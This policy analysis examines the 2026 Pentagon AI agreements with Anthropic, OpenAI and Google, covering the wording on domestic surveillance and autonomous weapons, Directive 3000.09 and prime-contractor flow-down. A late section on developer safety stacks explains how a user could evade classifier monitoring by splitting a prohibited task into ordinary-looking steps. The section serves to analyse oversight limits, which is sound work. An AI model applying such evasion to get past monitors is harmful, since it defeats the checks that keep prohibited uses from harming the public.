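Anthropic and OpenAI both say the military should not use their models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Yet on February 27, 2026, the Department broke with Anthropic over those limits and, hours later, reached an agreement with OpenAI. Much of the difference is in the wording. Anthropic wanted to prohibit both uses even where the law allows them. OpenAI agreed to permit all lawful purposes, and most of its limits refer to laws and policies the government already has to follow.

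### Which terms are public

None of the agreements for classified networks is public in full. Outsiders have excerpts OpenAI chose to publish, a court's summary of Anthropic's policy, redacted contract papers, and press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

The public wording of Anthropic's two limits, "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court took those words from an undisputed declaration, not from the usage policy itself, so the definitions and exceptions are unclear. In Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, a company spokesman says that every draft of Anthropic's proposed language included at least one exception, which would have allowed missile defense "and similar uses".

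OpenAI has published more contract language than any other developer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the central clause, which the company posted on February 28. The clause lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then sets these limits:

- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also will not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same authorities.
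- AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing before deployment. For this rule the clause cites DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, in the version dated January 25, 2023.
- Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, with the National Security Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and with Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence. It must also follow the Department directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose.
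- The Department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". US persons are citizens, permanent residents and some US organizations.
- Domestic law enforcement use must stay within the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other law.

After critics said the surveillance terms were weak, OpenAI announced two additions on March 2. Under the first, the Department may not let the system be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The second records the Department's understanding that the first prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including when done with personal information from commercial sellers.

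According to OpenAI's website, any use by the Department's intelligence agencies "would require a new agreement". But The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that mentions only "a follow-on modification to our contract". The Department could get a modification more easily than a new agreement. Neither phrase is quoted from the contract itself.

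Some contract papers became public after The Intercept sued for them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a February 27 amendment to OpenAI's agreement. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", and the government redacted that entire section. The papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that the two companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks. Two of the documents indicate that the Department asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. The Department and OpenAI both say that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

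Google has confirmed its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web, but has not published the text, so the wording is public only through press reports. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which relies on the news site The Information, the agreement permits use for "any lawful government purpose". One sentence in it names two things that the system "should not be used for": mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets. That sentence ends with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The Jerusalem Post reports that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

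Almost nothing is public about the other agreements. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies, the seven named in early news reports plus Oracle, and describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) uses nearly the same phrase in its announcement. San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* cites a person familiar with one unnamed company's agreement, who said that it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights.

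| Developer | Contract wording in public | What the company or the Department says about it | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A court's summary of two prohibitions | Proposed drafts allowed missile defense | Full definitions and exceptions |
| OpenAI | The February 28 clause and the March 2 additions, as OpenAI published them | The contract fixes the law at signing; intelligence agencies are excluded for now | The oversight section, the termination terms and any clause on which document prevails |
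| Google | Several phrases, as The Information reported them | Google opposes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" | The full text and any definitions |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | None for classified networks | The Department describes "lawful operational use" | Whether any usage limit exists |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | None | The same description from the Department | Whether any usage limit exists |

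No developer appears to have announced a change to this wording since March. OpenAI said on May 1 that its agreement was still the one it had announced in March. In September its spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three of OpenAI's public limits, which cover mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

### Prohibitions that go beyond the law

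Suppose the law lets the Department buy Americans' phone location records. A contract could state that the Department will not use a model to track Americans' locations. This free-standing prohibition would apply even though the tracking is legal. If the contract instead allowed tracking only as the law permits, it would prohibit only what was already illegal.

Amodei made this objection during the negotiations, in emails that The Next Web (2026) describes. He pointed out that US law permits some domestic surveillance and said the Pentagon's draft seemed to remove Anthropic's limits completely. Michael called the company's guardrails "just not workable".

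A clause that repeats the law can still be useful. As Tillipman explains in Washington Technology, OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but if its contract also requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment, it can call the same violation a breach of its own agreement. Someone still has to decide whether a violation occurred. Tillipman argues that, under an any-lawful-use standard, the government is the first to interpret what is lawful, and often the only one to do so at the time of use. She thinks this is partly why the Department accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's.

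Google's sentence is weaker than either kind of clause. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not be used for" has no legal weight, so such a use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google could answer that the sentence begins with "the parties agree", and that lacking a veto does not stop it from claiming breach. But lawyers who want to create a duty write "shall not" or "will not", as OpenAI's did, and a court would probably notice the difference.

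Google's sentence is also ambiguous because the phrase about human oversight comes at the end, after both surveillance and weapons, and could apply to both. If it does, the sentence does not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans, as long as a person oversees it appropriately.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where a law, regulation or policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09, which the clause cites in its next sentence, is the obvious place to look for such a requirement.

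The directive is mostly a set of design and approval rules. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive distinguishes weapons by who chooses the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives "fire and forget" homing munitions as an example of a semi-autonomous system.

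The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Both must also pass hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests. Most autonomous weapons that use lethal force also need senior approval, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering, a post now held by Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, joins them for the first.

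The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to certain supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles from sudden attacks. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for other weapons.

The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment, which can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgment over the use of force by deciding to launch a drone over a particular area for 30 minutes, even though nobody controls which targets the drone then selects.

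OpenAI's clause uses the words "human control," but the directive's main requirement is human judgment. The Department could argue that no policy requires human control of a weapon that has passed its reviews, so the prohibition does not apply. OpenAI could reply that the parties must have meant the directive's standard, since the prohibition would otherwise restrict very little. That reply is sensible, but even if it succeeded, it would hold the Department only to "appropriate levels" of judgment, and the Department decides what is appropriate.

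The word "independently" narrows the limit further. If OpenAI's model picks a target and passes it to another company's fire-control program, the Department could say that the model did not direct the weapon independently.

Some targeting software may also fall outside the directive, which does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. A language model that ranks targets on a headquarters computer, for example, is not obviously a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Department should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, and that this requires a new definition.

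### Who can change the directive

The deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 version of the directive, and the Department's leaders can replace it without a vote in Congress. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Department would reduce the risks to troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited the human judgment that commanders and operators could exercise. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also reported his concern about the compressed schedule. On July 24 the update was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which recommended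 tighter definitions but no complete rewrite. The Department does not appear to have published a new version since then, so the 2023 text remains the one to read for now. The Senate's defense bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law.

### Whether OpenAI's contract fixes the law at signing

OpenAI says a new directive would not loosen its limits. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Department must keep to those standards even if the government later changes them. Tillipman agrees that such a term would be a real restriction, because it could hold the Department to rules that no longer applied anywhere else, but she finds only limited support for it in the published excerpt.

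The support is strongest for Directive 3000.09, since the clause dates the version it cites. But the date is in the sentence about testing, while the prohibition on directing weapons is in a separate sentence that refers to "Department policy" without a date. If a revised directive kept the tests but dropped a requirement for human involvement, the Department could run the 2023 tests and argue that its current policy no longer requires human control.

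The case is much weaker for surveillance law. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and nobody would read the contract as restoring the 1978 text. Executive Order 12333 appears without a date, and a president can amend it by signing another order. The clause also refers to "applicable DoD directives", which most naturally means the ones that apply when an office uses the model. Since the parties dated only one policy, a court could infer that they meant to freeze only that one.

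General contract law gives OpenAI an argument, because courts often presume that the parties had in mind the law in force when they signed. An unpublished section could also settle the question with a phrase such as "as in effect on February 27, 2026". Based only on the published wording, OpenAI's statement is convincing for the testing rules but doubtful for everything else.

Even when a contract's text is fixed, its interpretation can change. OpenAI and the Department may agree today about what the Fourth Amendment requires, but Tillipman points out that this shared reading lasts only until the government's view changes. The Department could then do something new without any change to the wording.

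### The surveillance wording

The first March addition opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman thinks the phrase could either simply reinforce the prohibition or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the structure of the agreement favors the second reading, with the Department deciding what the law allows.

The second addition gives OpenAI a good answer because it specifically covers personal information that the Department buys, or uses after someone else has bought it. Government lawyers have treated such purchases as legal. If the prohibition covered only illegal surveillance, the words about purchased data would have almost no effect, and courts try not to read contracts that way. The March additions, unlike the February clause, therefore probably prohibit some surveillance that the law allows.

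The published limits cover only surveillance that is intentional or deliberate. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called this "the get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, relied on a similar word in 2013, when a senator asked him whether the National Security Agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

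A limit based on intent also deals poorly with one of the risks Anthropic raised. The company warned the Department that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". If an analyst asks a model about a foreign company and it returns profiles of 40 American employees, nobody has intentionally put those Americans under surveillance, but the profiles still exist. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results or setting up procedures for handling them. Without one or the other, she warns, the word "intentionally" may leave the prohibition with little effect.

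"Surveillance" has no published definition either. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would apply the word to a model that builds dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but the Department's history supports his doubt. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data and searched it without a warrant. The Pentagon said the agency's lawyers had approved. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), described in a brief in one of Anthropic's lawsuits how widely the Department and other agencies collect data, and the dangers of applying AI tools to it.

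That history also weakens one of OpenAI's reasons for confidence. The company says the Department made clear that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Both sides may sincerely agree with that statement but mean different things by it. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, said publicly that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze commercially available data at scale. A declassified 2022 intelligence report had already described the government, including the Department, collecting such data.

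### Why OpenAI thinks its terms are stronger

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Most of its reasons concern how it delivers the model rather than what the clause says. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety stack (the classifiers, refusals and monitoring around the model) and has security-cleared staff involved. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not provide. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had considered cloud-only deployment and rejected it as inadequate because a model in a distant data center can still make battlefield decisions over a network.

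On wording alone, OpenAI's surveillance clause is better than Anthropic's in one respect. Anthropic's prohibition covers "mass" surveillance, and it isn't clear how many people must be surveilled for it to apply. OpenAI's March additions have no such threshold, so they could protect a single American whom an analyst deliberately tracks. They also expressly address purchased data. Anthropic's weapons limit is much stronger than OpenAI's because it does not depend on what the Department's policy requires.

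### Four uses under each wording

In the first use, a model proposes targets for an officer to approve one at a time. All the published terms seem to allow this. Anthropic supports partly autonomous weapons, and Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was already proposing targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven. OpenAI's model would not direct a weapon independently in this use. Google's wording mentions target selection but allows it with appropriate oversight.

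None of the published terms sets a standard for the officer's approval. If a model proposes 300 targets in a ten-hour shift, one officer has an average of two minutes to review each. The officer might check the evidence carefully or click through the list, and either would count as human approval under all of them.

In the second use, a weapon selects and engages targets by itself after passing review under Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's prohibition covers this use if the weapon is lethal and is not a missile defense or similar system. This was an obstacle in the negotiations, and Michael told Amodei that the Department does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons. OpenAI's clause probably permits the use, because the review has settled what the Department's policy requires. That is hard to reconcile with the company's public promise, which rules out directing autonomous weapons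 and makes no exception for those that pass a review. Under Google's terms, the Department would say that the review provided appropriate oversight. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told The Information that this phrase does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

The third use is a search of purchased location data on Americans. If analysts follow thousands of phones to see who attended a protest, Anthropic's prohibition applies on any ordinary meaning of "mass surveillance", but it may not apply if they look up one person. OpenAI's February clause probably allows both, since the Department could cite its lawyers' approval and argue that its internal rules keep the monitoring from being "unconstrained". The March additions probably prohibit looking up one American's movements, because that is deliberate tracking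 with purchased data. They are less clear about a search for general patterns, such as traffic near a base, that incidentally reveals individuals.

The last of the four is foreign-intelligence work that incidentally collects data on Americans. The collection is incidental because the Americans are not the targets, but the agency expects it. An agency that monitors a foreign official's messages knows it will also collect messages from Americans who write to that official. Anthropic's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so it probably permits this. OpenAI's February clause permits it within the listed authorities, and the March additions do not prohibit it because surveillance of the Americans is not the purpose. The exclusion of intelligence agencies may restrict this work more than either the clause or the additions, but the combatant commands also have intelligence staff, and OpenAI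 has not said whether the exclusion covers them.

The case is harder when an analyst later searches the collected messages for an American by name. The search is deliberate, but the Department could still argue that it is only reading data it already holds lawfully, and that reading is not surveillance. None of the published wording settles whether such a search is surveillance.

| Use | Anthropic's prohibitions | OpenAI's February 28 clause | OpenAI with the March 2 additions | Google's reported terms |
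|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model proposes targets and an officer approves each | Permit it | Permits it | Same as February | Permit it with "appropriate" oversight |
| A weapon selects and engages targets after Directive 3000.09 review | Prohibit it if lethal, except missile defense and similar uses | Probably permits it | Same as February | Discourage it at most |
| Analysts search purchased location data on Americans | Prohibit mass searches; unclear for one person | Probably permits it | Probably prohibit tracking a person; unclear for general patterns | Discourage mass searches at most |
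| Foreign-intelligence work incidentally collects data on Americans | Probably permit it | Permits it within the listed authorities | Permit the collection; unclear for later searches by name | Probably permit it |

### Writing a clause that someone can test

A clause is testable if two people who know the same facts would usually agree on whether the Department broke it. Most of the uncertain entries in the table come from undefined words, so a drafter should start with those. It helps to describe an action instead of naming a category. In place of "domestic surveillance", a clause on location data could read:

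> The Department will not use the system to search, combine or analyze location records to identify or follow a U.S. person. This applies whether the Department bought, collected or received the records, and whether or not the law permits the search.

A reviewer could check that against what an analyst typed. The final words also remove the argument over "consistent with applicable laws". The clause still depends on purpose ("in order to"), so it needs a second rule for accidental results, such as deleting or masking any profile of an American that a search produces unintentionally. A weapons clause could require a named operator to select each target, and could state what information the operator must see first.

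An agreement should also state its exceptions. According to people familiar with the administration's view, Amodei said that during a missile attack the Pentagon should check with Anthropic. Anthropic calls that account "patently false". A written exception for missile defense would have avoided this dispute and made clear that commanders don't need to call Anthropic.

The clause should also specify who interprets it. The Department will not give that power to a developer, and a developer gains little from a limit that the Department alone interprets. As one compromise, the Department's general counsel could decide first and give written reasons, and either side could then take the question to a security-cleared expert they had jointly chosen at signing. OpenAI says the Department plans a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and officials. The group may be useful for discussing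 new capabilities, but OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue and mentions no power to interpret contracts.

The parties can fix the applicable law as of the day they sign by listing each authority "as in effect on" that date and attaching copies of the Department's directives. The date has to apply to every reference, including general ones such as "Department policy". The clause can add that stricter rules apply as soon as they take effect and that looser ones apply only if both parties sign. The parties could also attach the Department's current legal position on disputed subjects such as purchased data, so that a new interpretation would be as easy to notice as a new directive.

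Finally, the developer has to learn how its models have been used. More than 600 Google employees argued in an open letter that their company could not know how the military used its models in classified work. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

A notice procedure could require the Department to tell the developer before it starts a new kind of use, when it changes a policy that the clause relies on, and within a set number of days of discovering a possible violation. The notice would go to named employees with security clearances, through a classified channel if necessary. It should describe the use in enough detail for them to compare it with the definitions. For example, "searched purchased phone records for 12 named individuals, including 3 U.S. persons" would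 be specific enough to apply the location-data clause above, but "support to intelligence operations" would not.

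## Carrying the limit to the place of use and checking compliance

A usage restriction binds only the parties to the contract that contains it, and the people using the model may be working under a different contract. Claude reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic partnered with Palantir in 2024 to offer its models to the Department and began working with the Department directly only in 2025. A limit in the direct agreement would not automatically have covered an analyst using Claude inside Palantir's software. Tillipman notes that a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the integrator may govern that use, with different rights and remedies.

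### Passing terms through a prime contractor

A developer that supplies its model only through a prime contractor can hold that contractor to the license, but the Department made any promises to the contractor, not to the developer.

Procurement rules mostly govern terms that pass down the contracting chain. The FAR lists "flow-down" clauses that a prime contractor must put into its subcontracts. Before its overhaul, the FAR let the prime contractor add only a minimal number of other clauses for commercial products. No general rule makes a prime contractor pass its supplier's license terms up to the government, so the developer has to require this in the license, and the Department has to accept the terms.

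| Term | Direction | What can happen if a contract omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses, with definitions and exceptions | Up to the Department | The Department has made no promise about those uses |
| A ban on granting wider rights than the prime contractor holds | In the developer's license | The prime contractor sells "all lawful purposes" and the developer has a weaker claim against it |
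| Precedence over later orders | Up to the Department | A new order from another office cancels the limit |
| Notice of new users, new missions and suspected violations | Down to the developer | The developer learns of a new use from the press |
| Security rules that say who may see usage records | Down to the developer | The records exist, but nobody at the developer may read them |
| The conditions for suspending the model | Up to the Department | Commanders find out about the developer's right to suspend when it uses it |

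Suppose the developer's license bans searches of Americans' location records, but the prime contractor's agreement with the Department allows all lawful purposes. If an analyst lawfully searches those records, the Department has kept its agreement. But if the prime contractor promised the developer that its customers would comply with the license, it has broken the license, and the developer can make a claim against it or stop supplying it. The prime contractor still has to deliver a working system, and its easiest option may be to install a competitor's model.

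In the opposite mismatch, the Department's agreement bans the search but the developer's license doesn't. Only the prime contractor can normally complain then, and it may not want to quarrel with its largest customer. According to Albergotti, Palantir doesn't try to control how the US government uses its technology, as a matter of principle, so a developer with such a partner would be relying on a company that disagrees with usage limits to enforce them.

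The two contracts can also start with the same terms and later differ. A developer may update its policy every few months, while the prime contractor's agreement with the Department keeps the version attached at signing. The license should therefore specify how to treat an update that the Department has not accepted. Otherwise, the prime contractor could breach the license by allowing a use that its agreement with the Department requires it to allow.

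The Department has more influence over the developer through this chain than the developer has over the Department. In its brief, Anthropic lists some of the government's ordinary tools, such as directing changes to a contractor's subcontracting arrangements, within the contract's general scope, or negotiating a modification that removes a subcontractor. A subcontractor has no similar way to change what the government does.

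Some military work uses a model without making the developer a subcontractor. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department distinguished in court between a developer that is a formal subcontractor on a specific project and one whose model a contractor uses under a general license, for instance to write software for a national security system. In the second case, the developer's usage policy covers what the contractor's programmers do with the model. The finished software may contain no part of the model, so the policy probably doesn't cover what the Department of War later does with that software, even if the software tracks people or selects targets.

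A limit works best in this chain when the contractor asks first. Albergotti recounts that in September 2025, contractors working with federal law enforcement asked Anthropic to let them use its tools for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic refused to make an exception, and could do so before its tools were used this way because the contractors had told it what they wanted to do.

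### Claude Gov on partner platforms

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department's "platform partners" agreed to the usage policy for Claude Gov. Anthropic says in its brief that the Department itself operated subject to the policy, which had a government-specific addendum. Both accounts can be true if the partners' contracts passed the policy on to the Department, but those contracts are not public. Michael's March 2 memo gives some support to Anthropic's account. He wrote that a disputed use was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor, so the Department at least knew about those terms and judged its own conduct by them.

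Undisputed evidence shows that Anthropic could do little once it had supplied a model to the Department or a prime contractor. Outside cloud providers and the Department then ran security tests and evaluated the model on prompts resembling real work, comparing its answers with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic responded to feedback but did not run or supervise these evaluations.

After deployment, Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts or operate any classifier on the system, so the usage policy was, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic said in its brief that, in practice, it could influence how its models worked for the Department only before deployment.

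Training was Anthropic's one technical means of limiting use, and the company had trained Claude Gov to refuse less in some areas. The ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material, for example, which would make it useless to an intelligence analyst. Anthropic could have trained Claude Gov to refuse mass surveillance requests, but a model that processes one prompt at a time may not detect that a prompt is part of a surveillance program. A request to match 50 names with 50 addresses could be part of such a program, or it could come from an office planning an evacuation.

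Anthropic could not see the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitoring tool, and the court does not say who could. If a partner or an office in the Department kept them, the contract could have required it to send Anthropic a monthly count of high scores for each group of users, without the prompts. Forty high scores from an office that schedules truck repairs would not prove a violation, but they would give Anthropic a reason to ask how the office was using Claude.

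Without such reports, Anthropic had to rely on what others told it. In February 2026 a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had followed its usage policy in all cases (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). A spokesperson said Anthropic worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance. The company may have been right, but it could not have checked the Department's prompts to confirm this.

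### The question about the Venezuela operation

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether its use was connected with Palantir. The Wall Street Journal reported that there was a connection with Palantir, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Albergotti writes that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but he doubts it played a meaningful role. People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up only 10 to 20 percent of one of the company's customized applications.

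The argument that followed was about a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir. A senior defense official told Albergotti that an Anthropic official had discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at a regular check-in. By this account, the executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, worried that it might resist such uses, and told the Pentagon. Fortune reports that Michael later gave a similar account on the *All-In* podcast and described the episode as part of how the Department realized how much it relied on Anthropic. A senior administration official told Axios that merely asking whether the military had used the software implied that Anthropic "might not approve if it was".

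Anthropic called this account false. It said it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Department, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". In the appeals case it suggested there had been a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The court records settle only part of this. In a sworn declaration, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of the technology. The district court called this the "Operation Incident" and did not name Venezuela or Palantir in its account of the facts. It could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to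 stop the use. The parties also do not dispute that Amodei told the Department, before it took action against Anthropic, that the company had no objection. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court connected the incident with the Maduro raid through press reports that Anthropic had submitted. Those reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Anthropic's denial does not rule out technical discussions, and someone could ask "how did the model perform?" as a technical question while an executive whose product depends on the model hears it as a warning. No notes of the conversation are public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right about its tone. But the evidence that Anthropic threatened the operation is weak. The company could not switch the model off and took no known step to interfere, and Michael himself wrote that its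 terms permitted the use. On the known facts, capturing a foreign leader also would not breach either of the limits that Anthropic later refused to drop.

The Department's general worry is easier to defend. Military planners told Albergotti they feared relying on a company like Palantir and then learning, during an operation, that one of its suppliers' requirements prevented them from using the company's software. That could happen if a developer's license with a prime contractor allows the developer to suspend service and the Department has never seen that term.

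A formal procedure for questions would help both sides. The contracts could let the developer ask whether a particular use is within the policy, and require an answer through cleared staff within, say, 30 days. They could state that a question is neither an objection nor notice of a suspension. The Department should receive each question in writing, so that it doesn't have to rely on a prime contractor's impression of a conversation.

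By early October the Department had replaced Claude, which it had used through Maven to analyze intelligence, with other models, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though Palantir has a commercial reason to say so. Even so, the switch took about seven months, and Palantir remained the prime contractor after Anthropic lost its place. A developer that reaches the military through another company's platform should not assume that it will be hard to replace.

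### What OpenAI says it controls

OpenAI's cloud-only deployment, safety stack and cleared staff give it some of the technical control that Anthropic lacked. OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training or with "guardrails off". It can run and update classifiers, which it says will let it "independently verify" that the Department does not cross OpenAI's red lines. The cleared staff include safety researchers as well as engineers who work alongside the government.

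In a typical system of this kind, a user's request goes to the server and a classifier estimates how likely it is to involve a prohibited use. If the estimate is high enough, the system can refuse the request, or answer it and flag it for human review. A second classifier may check the model's answer before the user sees it. These checks can stop a prohibited use before it happens, which a contract cannot do by itself. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement.

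A classifier, however, is much better at recognizing a subject than a purpose. It can be trained to detect requests for Americans' location records, but it may be unable to determine whether an analyst has a warrant, is looking for a kidnapped soldier or is following a journalist. A user can also divide a prohibited task into steps that look ordinary, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, merging two lists and drawing a map. To connect the steps, the system would have to store and compare requests over time, which the Department might not allow for secret work.

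False alarms are another difficulty because prohibited uses are probably rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Department sends a million requests a day and 100 of them break the agreement. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would flag 90 violations and about 10,000 permitted requests each day, even though a classifier this accurate would be useful in many settings.

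| | Requests a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 90 |
| Permitted requests | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be a real violation. At one minute each, reviewing the flags would take 168 hours a day, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If the system refused all flagged requests instead, it would block nearly 10,000 permitted ones a day. OpenAI could raise the flagging threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would miss more violations.

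Cleared staff can provide context that a classifier lacks. An engineer who sits with an intelligence team may know why it wants a list of names. But a clearance does not give someone access to every program, and people who learn of a violation through secret work generally can't describe it to colleagues who lack clearance. OpenAI has not said whether its cleared staff can stop a use themselves or who they would report it to. The agreement should name cleared executives and lawyers who can receive such reports, because an engineer can do little to enforce the contract without telling someone with authority at the company.

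### If a classifier blocks a lawful use

Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks something that the any-lawful-use term would permit. The published text doesn't answer this. OpenAI says on its website that it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. The contract may repeat those words in its section on system oversight, but the government redacted that section.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the published clause permits the Department to use its system without promising that the system will do everything the Department asks. The clause says the Department "may use the AI System" for all lawful purposes, and the system OpenAI agreed to supply includes its safeguards. The clause also qualifies that permission with the words "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could say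 that its classifiers are among those protocols.

The Department could answer that "operational requirements" is in the same list, and that its right to all lawful uses would mean little if OpenAI could take any of them away by adjusting a classifier. It could also argue that a filter looks like a safety protocol when it stops a model from giving dangerously wrong targeting advice, but more like a usage restriction that the Department refused to sign when it blocks a lawful search because OpenAI disapproves of it. Hegseth's January memo supports this reading of what the Department wanted, but a memo to his own staff would not be strong evidence of what both parties agreed to.

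On the published wording, OpenAI has the better argument against a breach claim, because that wording never promises that the model will answer. But OpenAI could still lose the work. In a staff meeting that Tillipman describes, Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that the quality of OpenAI's models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. This suggests that OpenAI's ability to keep its safety stack depends partly on having a better model than its competitors.

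The parties could avoid much of this argument with an override procedure. The contract could say that a block is not a breach, and that a named official may request an override by stating the purpose and legal basis. For most categories, OpenAI would have to grant the override within a few hours, and the system would record it. The Department could not override blocks on the few uses that the contract prohibits outright. This procedure would correct false alarms quickly for the Department and give OpenAI a record of what the Department said it was doing.

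### What remains on an isolated network

Many classified systems have no connection to the public internet. A model can still run in a cloud on such a network, as Claude did in Amazon's, so the developer of a "cloud-only" model may or may not be able to reach the servers. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers, which would require either cleared staff who work inside the network or a process for bringing in new software. The Department probably has to approve either one, and OpenAI has not published the arrangement.

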